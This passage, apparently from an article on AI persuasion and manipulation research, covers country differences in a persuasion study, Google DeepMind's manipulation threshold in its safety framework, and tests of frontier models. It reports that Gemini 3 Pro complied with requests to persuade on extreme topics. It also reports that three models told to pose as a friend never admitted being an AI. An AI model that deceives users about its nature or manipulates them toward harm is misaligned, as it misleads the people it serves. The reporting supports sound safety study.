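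The topics also differed between countries. Indian participants discussed farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and gig work, while Americans discussed public broadcasting, healthcare for people on low incomes and facial recognition. Only facial recognition came up in more than one country. The Indian results still give another reason to measure belief and action separately. In conversations about policy and health, Indian participants were less likely than others to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to commit to an action, including one that cost money.

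### From test results to release decisions

Google DeepMind uses such experiments to decide how to handle new models. Its safety framework sets Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. Google DeepMind (2025) added one for harmful manipulation. Its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro lists manipulation among the risks assessed, alongside cybersecurity and information about weapons.

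In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called its manipulation threshold "exploratory". The threshold concerns models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* still treats manipulation as a form of misuse. The outside commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* dates that version to April 17, 2026.

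To apply the threshold, the company has to infer severe harm from odds ratios and small bonuses. The study by Akbulut and colleagues sets no cut-off, and any cut-off based on its odds ratios would depend on the cards, because weaker cards would make the same model look more dangerous. The study also tested only one model, so it can't show whether Gemini 3 Pro is more manipulative than its predecessor.

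Akbulut and colleagues note that three other developers, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, also refer to manipulation or related ideas in their model cards or published rules for model behaviour. Such a reference doesn't commit a company to delaying a release over a bad test result.

Outside researchers have compared whether the companies' models will attempt harmful persuasion at all. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on extreme topics such as radicalisation. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request in their test, even though they did nothing to bypass its safeguards.

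Refusals matter for a release decision because a persuasive model that won't help a terrorist recruiter is less dangerous than one that will. But a model can refuse only what it recognises as harmful. Gressel and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 their instructions for posing as a friend, then asked each model 100 times, in five different ways, to admit to being an AI, and none ever did.
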